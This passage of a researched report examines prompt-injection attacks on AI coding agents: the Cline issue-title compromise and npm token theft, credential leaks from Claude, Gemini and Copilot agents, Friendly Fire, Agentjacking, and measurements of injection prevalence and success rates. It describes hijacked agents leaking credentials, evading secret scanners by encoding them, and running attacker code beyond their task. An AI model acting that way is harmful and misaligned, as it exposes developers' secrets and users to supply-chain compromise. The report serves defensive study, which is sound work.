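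Cline also had a job that published a test version every night at about 2 a.m. UTC. The job loaded packages from the cache and held publishing credentials. An attacker who controlled the issue agent could therefore put altered packages in the cache and wait for the nightly job to run them. The job for production releases did not use the cache.

GitHub doesn't let a job overwrite an existing cache entry, and the agent's job lacked permission to delete one. But GitHub removes old entries when a cache grows too large, so legitimate entries could still be replaced. In November 2025, it began removing old entries immediately instead of once a day, which Khan says made replacing the legitimate ones much easier.

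An attacker could do as much damage with Cline's credentials for test releases as with its production ones. The VS Code Marketplace and Open VSX tie a publishing token to a publisher, not to one extension, and Cline released its test and production extensions under the same publisher. An npm token can be limited to one package, but Cline used the same package for both kinds of release. Anyone who took the three tokens from the nightly job could send an update to Cline's ordinary users, many of whom receive updates automatically.

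None of these techniques was new, and the cache is dangerous even without an AI agent. In May 2026, an attacker reached the release job of TanStack, a JavaScript project, through the same kind of shared cache. The attacker got in by proposing a code change, according to SafeDep's *Cache Poisoning Through pull_request_target* (2026). At Cline, the agent made the first step easier because an attacker only had to write an issue title, rather than contribute code or take over a maintainer's account.

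### Unanswered reports and the wrong token

Khan reported the flaw on January 1, 2026, through GitHub's private reporting system and by email. Khan tried again on January 8, January 18 and February 7, including with a message to Cline's chief executive, but received only a ticket number that appeared to be automatically generated. Khan published the details on February 9. Within 30 minutes, Cline removed the agent and began replacing its credentials. It also stopped its publishing jobs from using the cache.

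Replacing a credential helps only if the old one stops working. Cline disabled the old tokens for the two extension marketplaces, but for npm it deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active. Cline had checked npm's management page for the organization, which showed no active tokens, but that page did not list the exposed one.

The next day, an anonymous person emailed Khan, claiming to hold npm and Open VSX credentials for Cline that still worked, and Khan passed this on to Cline. Cline replied on February 11 that it had revoked every token and had found no unauthorized releases. There had been none at that point, but an audit of past releases can't show whether an old token still works. Cline now tests the old credential after replacing it.

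At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on February 17, someone used the surviving token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026) records that the only altered file was the one that describes the package to npm. The change made npm install OpenClaw alongside Cline. OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent and not malicious in itself, but Cline's users had not asked for it.

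StepSecurity's monitoring flagged the release 14 minutes after it appeared, based on the time given in Likhith's *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (2026). Cline published a corrected version at 11:23 a.m. and marked the compromised one as deprecated seven minutes later, so the release was live for about eight hours. Particle.news' *Cline CLI npm Token Compromise Pushed Tainted Release That Installed OpenClaw* puts the downloads at roughly 4,000. Automated systems also download packages, so this figure is not a count of affected people. Microsoft saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* (2026).

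Cline describes the effect on users as low, which fits what the attacker chose to publish. However, the attacker could have used the same token to publish a program that stole passwords, as the malicious Nx packages did. In its first reply to Khan, Cline had also said that its rule requiring a maintainer to approve production releases had reduced the exposure. But that rule applied to releases made through Cline's pipeline, and a thief with the token could publish to npm directly.

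### What is known about the theft

Cline has confirmed that the npm token was compromised and that a third party used it. Its post-mortem explains how an attacker could have gone from an issue title to the token, but it doesn't document that any of those steps happened. Two outside investigations provide some of the missing evidence.

Khan had been watching the public logs of Cline's pipeline since reporting the flaw. Between January 31 and February 3, several nightly jobs failed in an unusual way that Khan recognized as a sign of a tampered cache. Khan called the issue agent the most obvious way in but was unsure whether the intruder had used it. The failures are good evidence that someone had reached the cache but weaker evidence of theft, because according to Khan, this kind of failure occurs when the tampering goes wrong.

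In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Zenity co-founder Bargury (2026) describes using an AI investigation tool to search archived records of public GitHub activity. The records included a deleted issue that an unknown account had opened on Cline's project at 03:51 UTC on January 28. The account had a name easily mistaken for GitHub's own automation, and the issue's title contained an injection copied from Khan's tests. About five minutes later, the account closed the issue and changed the title to make the issue look like a mistake.

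Khan confirmed to Bargury that those tests were run in a public copy of the project. Anyone following Khan's activity could have seen them from January 2. The attack on Cline's agent came 12 days before Khan's post of February 9, which rules out the suspicion that the post gave the attacker the idea.

Bargury has high confidence that the same account took the publishing credentials and later released version 2.3.0. The archive preserves the issue with its time and author, which is strong evidence of the attempt. The theft of the credentials and the account's link to the release are reasonable inferences. Bargury could not recover the code the injected title was meant to run, although the report's list of evidence describes one copy as recovered, without showing it. Neither investigator presents a log of the token leaving the pipeline or a record connecting the account to the npm release three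 weeks later.

Bargury's summary also gets the timing wrong, dating the compromise of the credentials to the minute the account opened the issue. If the attacker used the cache, they could not have obtained the tokens until the next nightly job, about 22 hours later. The failed jobs that Khan noticed began even later.

Bargury suspects a bug hunter, someone who looks for security flaws in return for rewards. That would explain why the account had tried a different attack the day before on a test project that the software company New Relic had set up for bug hunters, and why the release contained no malware. The release itself fits less well, because bug hunters normally report a flaw without pushing unrequested software to a company's users.

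### A change for each link

The attack depended on every step, so Cline could have stopped it in several places. The table pairs each step with one change that would have prevented it. Khan proposed some of these changes in February, Cline has since adopted several, and GitHub added others during 2026.

| Link | Change that would have broken it |
|---|---|
| Any GitHub user could start the agent | Let only project members start it |
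| The agent treated the title as an instruction | No dependable change exists, because an agent that sorts issues has to read them |
| The agent could run commands | Limit it to reading files and answering issues |
| The agent's job could alter files that the release job used | Keep the cache out of release jobs, or stop jobs that outsiders can trigger from writing to it |
| Credentials for test releases could publish production releases | Use a separate publisher and a separate npm package for test releases |
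| The release job held a long-lived npm token | Have npm accept releases on short-lived proof that they come from Cline's pipeline |
| The stolen token survived the replacement | Test the old token to confirm that it no longer works |
| The token alone was enough to publish | Require a person to approve each npm release with a second login factor |

Taking away the command tool would have been the easiest of these changes. The agent didn't need it to sort issues, and without it an injected title might have caused a strange reply or a wrong label, but it wouldn't have given an attacker control of the machine. Cline removed the agent altogether and says any future automation of this kind will be read-only.

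The cache change protects projects even if their developers have never thought about the problem. Since June 26, 2026, jobs that outsiders can trigger have been able to read the main branch's cache but not write to it (GitHub, *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers*, 2026). This includes jobs triggered by opening an issue, so Cline's agent could no longer pass altered files to the nightly job through the cache. A small number of projects run somewhat slower because their jobs can no longer save to the cache.

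Cline now publishes to npm only with short-lived proof of identity. If it had done so earlier, an attacker might still have run code inside the release job and published something while the job ran. But the attacker would have had no token to keep, and Cline's failure on February 9 would not have mattered.

The last change in the table was not available on npm in February. GitHub (2026), which owns npm, introduced it in May as an option that maintainers have to turn on. GitHub also announced that version 12 of npm would stop packages from running scripts during installation unless the user approves them. This restriction would have blocked the OpenClaw installation, which relied on such a script. An attacker could still have altered the Cline program itself, and the altered code would have run whenever a developer started Cline.

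### Credentials leaked by Claude, Gemini and Copilot

In the Cline attack, the cache provided a way to reach credentials that the agent could not reach directly. In many pipelines, the agent's own job already holds something worth stealing. On April 15, 2026, the security engineer Aonan Guan showed this with agents from three vendors, in an attack called "Comment and Control". The name plays on "command and control", the channel that hackers use to direct machines they have taken over. This attack uses GitHub as that channel. The attacker writes instructions in an issue or a proposed change, and the agent posts the stolen credentials back on GitHub, so the attacker needs no server.

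The table summarizes the results in Guan's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026).

| Agent | Where the attacker wrote | What leaked | Where it appeared | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review (Anthropic) | Title of a proposed change | An Anthropic key and a GitHub token | A review comment and the job's log | $100 |
| Gemini CLI Action (Google) | Issue title and comments | A Gemini key | A public comment | $1,337 |
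| Copilot Agent (GitHub) | Hidden text in an issue | Four credentials, including GitHub and Copilot tokens | A file in a proposed change | $500 |

The first two agents can start automatically when someone files an issue or proposes a change. Copilot needs a person to assign it the issue, but that person is unlikely to notice the attacker's text because GitHub's normal page view hides it. The agent still receives the text in full.

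Copilot had the strongest defenses of the three agents. GitHub removed credentials from the environment in which the agent ran commands, scanned the agent's changes for secrets before publishing them, and restricted its network connections. Guan got past each of these defenses. The agent could still read the credentials from other programs on the same machine. The scanner detected secrets by their format, so it missed them once the agent had encoded them. The network restriction allowed traffic to GitHub because the agent has to send its work there, and the attacker could collect the encoded credentials from GitHub.

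These attacks were demonstrations. By default, GitHub withholds a project's secrets from jobs started by changes that outsiders propose from their own copies of the code. That version of the attack can work only if a project's maintainers have chosen a setup that provides the secrets to those jobs. Guan says such projects exist but doesn't count them.

The vendors' repairs were narrow. Anthropic rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10, blocked the command Guan had used and expanded its documentation. It also said that the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection", a serious limitation in a program that reviews other people's code for security flaws. Guan points out that another command can get the same information, and argues for listing what an agent may use instead of what it may not. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*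 reports that Guan did not attempt a full bypass of Anthropic's fix.

Google added warnings to the agent's instructions but did not change its tools. GitHub first closed the report as a known issue that it could not reproduce. It reopened the report after Guan supplied more evidence, then described the problem as an existing design limitation that it was working to reduce.

None of the three companies published an advisory or assigned the flaws CVE numbers, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties*. Microsoft had done so for ShareLeak a few months earlier. Maintainers who run older versions of these agents may therefore not know to update them.

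### The same weakness in other pipelines

Guan then worked with researchers at Johns Hopkins University to look for the problem on a larger scale. In *Comment and Control*, Fendley, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 112,568 GitHub workflows, the files that define pipeline jobs. They built a program that checks whether an outsider's text can reach an agent, attacks a private copy of the project with fake credentials in it, and rewords the attack after each failure. It hijacked 4,174 workflows, or about 3.7%. The collection included workflows without agents, so the share among those with agents must be higher.

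The researchers also compared layers of defense across nine combinations of agent and model. Their program needed an average of 1.0 to 2.3 attempts to get past the model's training and the warnings in its prompt, and 2.3 to 6.0 attempts to get past the restrictions in the surrounding software as well. When the researchers withheld information about the agent's tools and limits, the program failed in four of the nine combinations within its ten attempts. This suggests that reconnaissance like Zenity's is worth an attacker's time. Most of the models dated from 2025, and newer ones may resist better.

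Fendley and colleagues recommend letting only authorized users start an agent, as in the first row of the table of links, but they describe two ways around this restriction. An attacker can hide instructions from the maintainer who starts the agent, as Guan did with Copilot. An attacker can also submit harmless text, wait for a maintainer to approve it, and change it before the agent reads it. A project that relies on approval therefore has to make sure the agent receives exactly what the maintainer saw.

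*GitInject* (2026) describes an attack that failed against two workflows, one built on Claude and the other on Gemini. The issue text asked the agents for a GitHub token under the pretext of a security audit. The models resisted direct requests for credentials better in issues than in proposed code changes. This is consistent with Khan's results at Cline, because Khan's title asked the agent to install software rather than hand over a credential, and installing software looks like ordinary work.

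Removing an agent's tools may also be insufficient if a later step in the job uses the model's output without checking it. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026) describes a workflow template from GitHub's official collection that had a model summarize each new issue and then inserted the summary into a command. An outsider who could influence the summary could run a command, even though the model had no tool for doing so. The same study found a related flaw in a Google workflow, which Google has since changed.

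GitHub now offers its own product for running agents in pipelines, Agentic Workflows. *GitLost* (Levi, 2026) showed that an issue in an organization's public project could make such an agent disclose data from the organization's private projects. The attacker did not need an account with the organization.

The companies that sell coding agents have made similar mistakes in their own projects. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, researchers demonstrated attacks on Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex running in their vendors' own repositories, and stole keys and tokens. eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* (2026) reports that the vendors shipped similar default settings to customers, who could inherit the same weakness. In November, *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining* (Worty and Madder, 2026) described an attack chain much like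 Cline's in OpenAI's Codex project. It started with an agent that labeled issues, went through a cache, and ended with control over the official npm package.

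## Security reviews that ran the attacker's program

Cline's agent could run commands, although sorting issues didn't require it. An agent that checks software for security flaws has a better reason to run them, because testing a program often means running it. In July 2026, Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, showed how an attacker could exploit this in an attack they called "Friendly Fire". They asked two coding agents to test the security of a software library, and both ran a hostile program that came with it.

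### The agents, the library and the attacker

The two agents were Anthropic's Claude Code, run with Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, and OpenAI's Codex, run with GPT-5.5. Both were standard Linux installations without plugins or extra tools. The researchers switched on modes that let the agents work with few interruptions. In Claude Code's "auto mode", a classifier checks the agent's commands and allows those that seem safe. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes the equivalent in Codex, where a second AI agent takes the user's place when the first asks to act outside its sandbox. Both companies present these modes as safer than removing all restrictions.

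The library was a copy of geopy, which Python programmers use to look up map coordinates. The researchers added the hostile program to their copy, and the library's documentation described it as a routine part of a security review. When the user asked for a security test, the agents ran the program without asking for approval. This is remote code execution, in which an attacker runs programs of their choice on someone else's machine.

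The attacker must be able to change the library's files, and the victim must download the altered copy and have an agent examine it. The attacker needs no access to the victim's computer or the agent's settings. Milanov and Khlaaf considered two kinds of attacker. One is a library's own maintainer. In May 2026, news broke that the maintainer of jqwik, a Java testing tool, had added instructions for AI agents to delete jqwik tests and code. Claude Code caught the instructions, but some other agents did not. The other is an intruder who tampers with a popular library, as attackers did that spring with PyTorch Lightning, a library for training AI models. If a company's build pipeline has an agent check every update automatically, the attack could start without involving an employee.

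The researchers wrote the attack for Sonnet 4.6, and it worked unchanged on the other three models. In some runs, Sonnet 5 noticed that the added files didn't belong to the official library, and Opus 4.8 noticed an inconsistency in the program, but both ran it anyway. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 directly whether geopy contained any prompt injections, neither found any.

### Why a security reviewer is an unusual target

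A company can often protect an agent by keeping strangers' text away from it, for example by having Copilot ignore outside email. It can't do this with an agent that reviews code for security, because that agent's job is to read material that may be hostile. A company also has more reason to order a review of a library when it trusts the library less.

The reviewing agent often has permission to run the code it reads. Malware analysts face the same danger, so they normally open suspicious programs on an isolated machine with nothing valuable on it. A developer who asks a coding agent for a quick check may not think to take this precaution, because checking code sounds like reading it. The agent may then be working on a laptop that holds the developer's login keys and private code.

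In this experiment, the review itself caused the harm. Geopy never used the added program, so a developer who installed the altered library without checking it would have been safer from this attack than one who asked for a review.

### What the experiment left open

AI Now says it repeated the attack "numerous times, with success", but gives no success rate. The results show that the attack can work on all four models, but not how often it works or which model resists it best. The researchers stopped once the program had run, and did not try to escape from a sandbox, gain administrator rights or reach other machines.

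It is also unclear how much the program could have done under Codex. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says that Codex normally runs in a sandbox with limited file access and no network access, and that auto-review leaves those limits in place. Commands that stay within the limits run without review. AI Now describes the program as running on the host machine but doesn't say whether it ran outside Codex's sandbox. The Hacker News (2026) reports that no sandbox was in the way but doesn't distinguish between the two agents. If Codex's default limits applied, the program could have damaged the project's files but would have had trouble sending anything to the attacker.

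Both tools are general coding agents. The experiment did not include Claude Code Security or Codex Security, the products Anthropic and OpenAI offer specifically for finding security flaws.

In July, The Hacker News knew of no real attacker using Friendly Fire. *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026) describes a related case that appeared in October. The company Forever Security found an instruction file for coding agents in a customer's downloads folder. The file contained instructions to install a known malicious package. Forever says it stopped the agent before any code ran, and it couldn't determine how the file had got there. The case didn't involve a security review, but Milanov and Khlaaf's attack also worked through instruction files of this kind.

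### False error reports sent to coding agents

A month before Friendly Fire, Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) described a similar attack on agents that fix bugs and called it "Agentjacking". The attack uses Sentry, a service that collects error reports from websites and apps. A website sends its reports with a key that Sentry intends to be public, so an outsider can use the same key to send a false report.

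When a developer asks a coding agent to fix an error, the agent fetches the error report through Sentry's MCP connection. A false report contains the attacker's instructions, written as repair advice. The agent follows them and runs the attacker's program with the developer's permissions. That program can then reach cloud keys, GitHub tokens and the addresses of private code. Like a security reviewer, the agent has to read outside text and often has to run commands to do its job.

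Tenet found 2,388 organizations with exposed keys and says more than 100 agents acted on its false reports. The first number is a poor measure of how many companies are at risk, because an exposed key lets outsiders send reports, but the company's developers may not use an agent to read them. The second number is better evidence of the risk, though accounts of it differ. Tenet describes "controlled testing", with confirmed cases at organizations ranging from a Fortune 500 company to independent developers. SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports* says that assistants at more than 100 companies ran the test code. On either account, Tenet's code ran at real organizations, which AI Now did not attempt.

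The Hacker News reports an 85% success rate for Tenet but doesn't give the number of attempts. According to Hackread's *Agentjacking*, the attack worked with Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, on Windows and macOS and in automated cloud pipelines. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* reports that agents ran the code even when told to ignore it.

Tenet informed Sentry on June 3, and Sentry added a content filter. An attacker may be able to get past it by rewording the instructions, as with Microsoft's filter for Copilot Studio. Sentry can't easily restrict who submits error reports, since any visitor's browser may need to send one. Developers can protect themselves more reliably by preventing the agent from installing new software while it investigates an error.

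In August, Tenet described another technique, "Ghostjacking", in which a company's own agents reroute its email and web traffic around the firewall. Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* reports Tenet's claim that half of Fortune 500 companies are vulnerable. Tenet sells security for AI agents, and its figure does not measure how many companies have been attacked.

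### The argument against agents in cyber defense

AI Now advises organizations not to use AI agents for cyber defense, national security or critical infrastructure. But a US executive order of June 2, 2026 promoted AI tools for defense, and Anthropic and OpenAI were both encouraging people to check open-source software with their agents.

Like David C, Milanov and Khlaaf trace the flaw to the way language models mix instructions with data, and they believe that no change to the model can remove it. They then explain why they don't trust the protections around the model:

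- Classifiers look for patterns, and an attacker can write the same harmful program in endless ways.
- Sandboxes have flaws of their own. Two in Claude Code's sandbox became public in 2026, and an attacker who can already run a program inside a sandbox can use it to look for a way out.
- Human approval defeats the purpose of automation. People who see many requests also stop reading them carefully, and developers without security training may not recognize an attack.

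They conclude that no agent that can run arbitrary code or reach sensitive systems should read untrusted data. They say the same of agents whose output enters an automated pipeline unchecked or informs decisions about security and safety.

One attack worked on four models from two companies, which is good evidence that the weakness isn't limited to one product. It is weaker evidence that no future model could resist the attack. The researchers base that claim on how language models work, not on the experiment.

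They also call AI's value to attackers unproven, which makes the risks of using AI for defense look harder to justify. That claim was already doubtful in July, because Google Threat Intelligence Group had concluded in May that attackers were using AI on an industrial scale. If attackers find flaws faster with AI, defenders who give up agents may leave more of those flaws unrepaired.

### Automatic checks and human approval

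AI Now told both companies about its findings, although the attack fell outside their rules for reporting security flaws. Neither had replied to a request for comment when ITPro published *The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity*.

In July, users had to switch auto mode on. On August 14, Anthropic made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans, so many more people now use the mode that Friendly Fire exploited. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) doesn't mention Friendly Fire, but it reports prompt injection tests by Trajectory Labs, an outside company that Anthropic paid to run 72 attack scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's auto-review.

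Sonnet 5 in auto mode resisted every attack in Trajectory's study but ran the hostile program in AI Now's. Trajectory used a slightly newer version of Claude Code, which may explain part of the difference. The attacks also differed. Trajectory's were meant to cause harm such as data theft, fraud or phishing, and had been tuned against an older model, whereas AI Now designed its attack for a security review.

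Later in August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger got Claude Code, using Opus 5 in auto mode, to run an attacker's code by asking it to summarize a web page. Crosley, in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, reports that the attacks worked in three or four of every five runs. These samples are too small to establish a rate, but they show that a model with a perfect score on one set of attacks can still fail against new ones. Constantin (2026), in *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page*, reports that Anthropic told Rehberger the behavior was "working as designed".

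Anthropic and AI Now agree that human approval is a weak safeguard. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with a coding agent and replaced one of its permission requests with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it, while auto mode, which uses a classifier, blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Because human approval is weak, Anthropic favors letting a classifier decide, while AI Now advises against using the agent.

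Willison (2026) accepts that a classifier is better than constant requests for approval, but wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results. Willison can't see how any version of auto mode could stop a malicious package whose setup instructions look routine. AI Now built a similar attack.

Even a low miss rate is a problem for an agent that regularly handles hostile code. In tests by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, auto mode's classifier still missed 7% of attacks after Anthropic had strengthened it. If a reviewer encountered ten such attacks, and the classifier had the same independent chance of missing each one, the probability that it would miss at least one is:

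1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.52

The model might still refuse to carry out an attack that the classifier missed. Anthropic also warns that the 7% figure doesn't apply to ordinary use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find the classifier's failures. But people who plant hostile programs in libraries look for those failures too.

Anthropic says auto mode does not eliminate risk and recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. OpenAI says auto-review is "not a deterministic security guarantee" and should complement a good sandbox, not replace one.

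### Isolation and reading without running

Eljan Mahammadli of the AI company Polygraf AI agrees that a model update can't fix the flaw, but doesn't agree that the flaw rules out using agents for defense. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*, Mahammadli blames a common setup in which one agent reads untrusted data, runs commands and has access to sensitive systems, with only a classifier to restrain it. Mahammadli recommends separating those powers.

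Isolating the review in a sandbox is the best reply to AI Now. Sandboxes have had flaws before, so isolation can fail, but an attacker would need to exploit such a flaw in addition to the prompt injection. If the review runs on a temporary machine with no keys and no network connection, an attacker who controls the agent has little to steal. The protection also doesn't depend on the model recognizing the attack. AI Now is right that a determined attacker might still escape, which matters more to a power company than to a developer checking a map library.

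Another option is to let the agent read code but not run anything. Friendly Fire would then fail, because the agent couldn't start the program. The agent might still wrongly report that the library is safe, and *ALIBI* (2026) found that misleading comments in code can sway AI tools that look for vulnerabilities. A false report is a smaller problem than a hijacked machine if a person or another tool also checks the code. However, an agent that can't run code has a harder time confirming that a suspected flaw is real.

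Giving up AI reviewers would mean losing a tool that finds real defects. ITPro has reported OpenAI's claim that a model specialized for security work found thousands of vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. AI Now doesn't weigh discoveries like these against the danger. Much AI code review is also less risky than the experiment was, since an organization that checks its own code knows who wrote most of it. AI Now's advice is sound for an agent that examines a stranger's library on a machine full of credentials, but the experiment doesn't justify extending it to an agent that reads trusted code or works on an isolated machine.

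## How common the attacks are and how often they succeed

The cases so far show what attackers can do with a compromised agent, but they are a poor guide to how often such attacks happen or succeed, because researchers staged most of them and seldom published a success rate. Other researchers have searched web pages and company traffic for injected text, which gives some idea of how many people are trying. Others have attacked agents in tests and counted how often the agents followed the attacker's instructions. Both kinds of evidence are needed, because how often injected text appears does not determine how often it works.

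### Injected text on the public web

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched about half of what Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, collected in October 2025. The search covered 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly a website). They used a program to find 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, then checked the matches, since many pages quote such phrases only to explain the attack. Of 27,860 matches, they confirmed 12,075 as injections, on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts.

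That is about eight pages in a million, or one host in 87,000. The team found another 3,312 injections through Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines. These additional results don't measure how common injections are, because the team searched both services only for pages that contained the phrases.

Site operators had written about 81% of the Common Crawl injections into their own sites. Most of the rest came from outside contributors, such as people posting job ads, and only 220 (1.8%) came from users who left comments or similar content. Those 220 are the closest match to most of this report's cases, in which the attacker planted text in a system that belonged to someone else, although attackers can also set up their own websites.

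The table shows the apparent goals of the 15,387 injections from all three sources. Some injections had more than one goal, so the counts add up to more than 15,387.

| Apparent goal | Injections | Typical content |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system | 8,894 | Make it produce random numbers or other nonsense |
| Protect the site's content | 4,093 | Forbid reuse of personal details or copyrighted text |
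| Detect bots | 3,096 | Make an AI give itself away when it fills in a form |
| Replace the task, purpose unclear | 2,632 | Make it drop its instructions and do something else |
| Improve a reputation | 1,521 | Make it recommend a product or write a good review |
| Steal data | 13 | Make it reveal its instructions or secrets |

Only 13 injections, fewer than one in a thousand, were meant to steal data, and nine of those targeted only the developer's instructions to the model. Another 157, listed under disruption in the table, were meant to trigger a destructive command, such as one that deletes a database. Much of the rest appears to come from a dispute between publishers and the companies whose programs copy their pages. Of the affected pages that the Internet Archive had saved a year earlier, about two-thirds already contained an injection, which suggests standing notices more than an attack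 campaign.

Khodayari and colleagues call their count a lower bound. A search for known phrases misses unusual wording, most other languages and text inside images, and Common Crawl leaves out most pages that require a login. A bigger gap for a company with agents is that no web archive would contain the injections sent by email (Zenity's), in a help desk ticket (Costello's) or through a form (Capsule's). Aim's EchoLeak email read like ordinary office mail and never mentioned AI, so searching the recipient's mailbox for the same phrases would probably have missed it too.

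### Google's and Check Point's figures

For *AI threats in the wild*, published in April 2026, Brunner, Liu and Pande of Google searched several monthly versions of the same archive. They also started from known phrases, had Gemini judge whether each match was out of place on its page, and reviewed the results by hand. They found pranks, attempts to promote businesses, and traps for AI agents, including one that sent them to a page that never finishes loading. A few injections were written to steal data or delete files, but most of these looked like experiments by site owners.

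The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no count, so the rise could be from 25 injections to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. The team saw few advanced attacks on the public web, such as copies of the data theft techniques that researchers had published in 2025. Google expects attackers to use such techniques more widely, because agents are becoming more valuable targets and automation is making attacks cheaper.

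Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* uses data from the company's own AI security products. Detections of long malicious prompts rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, approaching 1% of everything observed in May, while detections of short ones stayed steady. Prompts that include emails, documents or web pages tend to be long, so Check Point takes the rise as a sign that indirect prompt injection is becoming an operational threat.

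Length is only a rough stand-in for indirect injection, because a user can also paste in a long jailbreak. A detection also means that software flagged a prompt, not that anyone confirmed an attack, and Check Point sells protection against such attacks. It's unclear whether the 1% is a share of all prompts or only of long ones, since the report's chart gives a separate rate for each length. In its July 14 summary, Check Point Research is a little more careful and calls indirect injection "more operationally relevant".

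The full report also cites the count by Khodayari and colleagues as evidence that prompt injection has moved from "proof-of-concept to routine use". That study supports routine use of injected text, but provides little evidence of routine attacks on companies. The same limitation applies to another case in the report, in which Microsoft found 50 examples, from 31 companies, of "Summarize with AI" links that carried hidden instructions. A single click made the user's assistant remember the company behind the link as a trusted source. The practice was fairly widespread, but marketers were responsible for it.

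### Why planted text often does nothing

A planted instruction can do harm only if an agent opens the page, its software passes the text to the model, the model obeys, and the agent has a tool that can do what the attacker wants. About half of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found were in HTTP headers, which are technical details that a web server sends with a page. If an agent's software gives the model only the text of the page, those injections would never reach the model.

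To test how often models obey injections, the same researchers chose 100 different ones and asked 13 models to summarize the pages containing them. Each model received every page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 runs. The models followed the injection in 81 runs, or about 1.6%. The rate was 3.9% for plain text, 1.1% for the page's HTML code or a browser snapshot, and 0.2% for the server's complete response. Small models followed injections most often, at a rate of 8% in plain text.

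The format seems to matter because HTML contains clues that text was hidden from human readers, and converting it to plain text removes those clues. But some of the low rates come from models that failed at the task altogether. About a quarter of the runs with complete server responses ended in an error, mostly because the input was too long for the model. In six runs, the model pointed out the injection and followed it anyway.

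Some of these successes were trivial, such as a summary in German. The models had no tools, so the experiment tested only whether planted text can influence what a model writes.

### AgentDojo and the US government's tests

Real attacks seldom leave enough data for outsiders to work out how often agents obey malicious instructions, so most success rates come from simulations. One exception was the Nx malware, which Claude refused to help in almost a quarter of interactions.

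AgentDojo, a free program from researchers at ETH Zurich, is a leading test of whether attackers can hijack AI agents. It simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a Slack chat and a bank, each with its own tools. In every scenario, a user gives the agent an ordinary task, and the material the agent reads contains another task planted by an attacker. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the attacker's task.

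A good score means that the model resisted the attacks in the test, but attackers can write new ones. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards institute NIST, described tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had been among the most resistant models on AgentDojo. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute then used some of the office tasks to write new attacks for this model, and tried those attacks on the remaining office tasks. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time, and the new attacks also worked in the other three settings.

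Claude 3.5 Sonnet is long out of date, and neither number describes a current agent. But the gap between them came entirely from the attackers' effort, so a low score on any fixed list of attacks doesn't show that an agent would resist attackers who try harder.

In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on leading US models to follow malicious instructions. In a simulation, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login credentials. The announcement gives only the ratio, so the underlying rates could be 1% and 12%, or 5% and 60%. It also openly promoted American AI, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

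### The public competitions of 2025 and 2026

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a competition that the security company Gray Swan ran in March and April 2025 with sponsorship from the AI Security Institute and several AI companies. Nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 simulated scenarios. They tried to make agents leak private information, take forbidden actions, produce forbidden content or adopt goals that conflicted with their rules. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, including at least one against every model.

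Contestants could type instructions to the agent or plant them in material that it read. Planted instructions succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for typed ones. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so this gap may have changed. It fits a report by Greshake and colleagues that Bing Chat refused a jailbreak from the user but complied with similar text on a web page.

Gray Swan's next large contest covered only indirect injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 attempts (3.2%) succeeded. Contestants had to make an agent take a harmful action, such as inserting a backdoor into a program. In most scenarios, they also had to keep the agent's final answer from revealing the attack. Dziemian (2026) calls it the largest indirect injection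 contest with both goals. The 2025 contest had over six times as many attempts, but it did not require concealment and allowed direct attacks.

The success rate ranged from 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% of about 19,600 against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded most often against agents that called tools such as email (4.8%), followed by agents that operated a computer screen (3.1%) and coding agents (2.5%). CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* stresses that more capable models were not uniformly safer and that the models differed sharply. A company can therefore reduce its risk through its choice of model.

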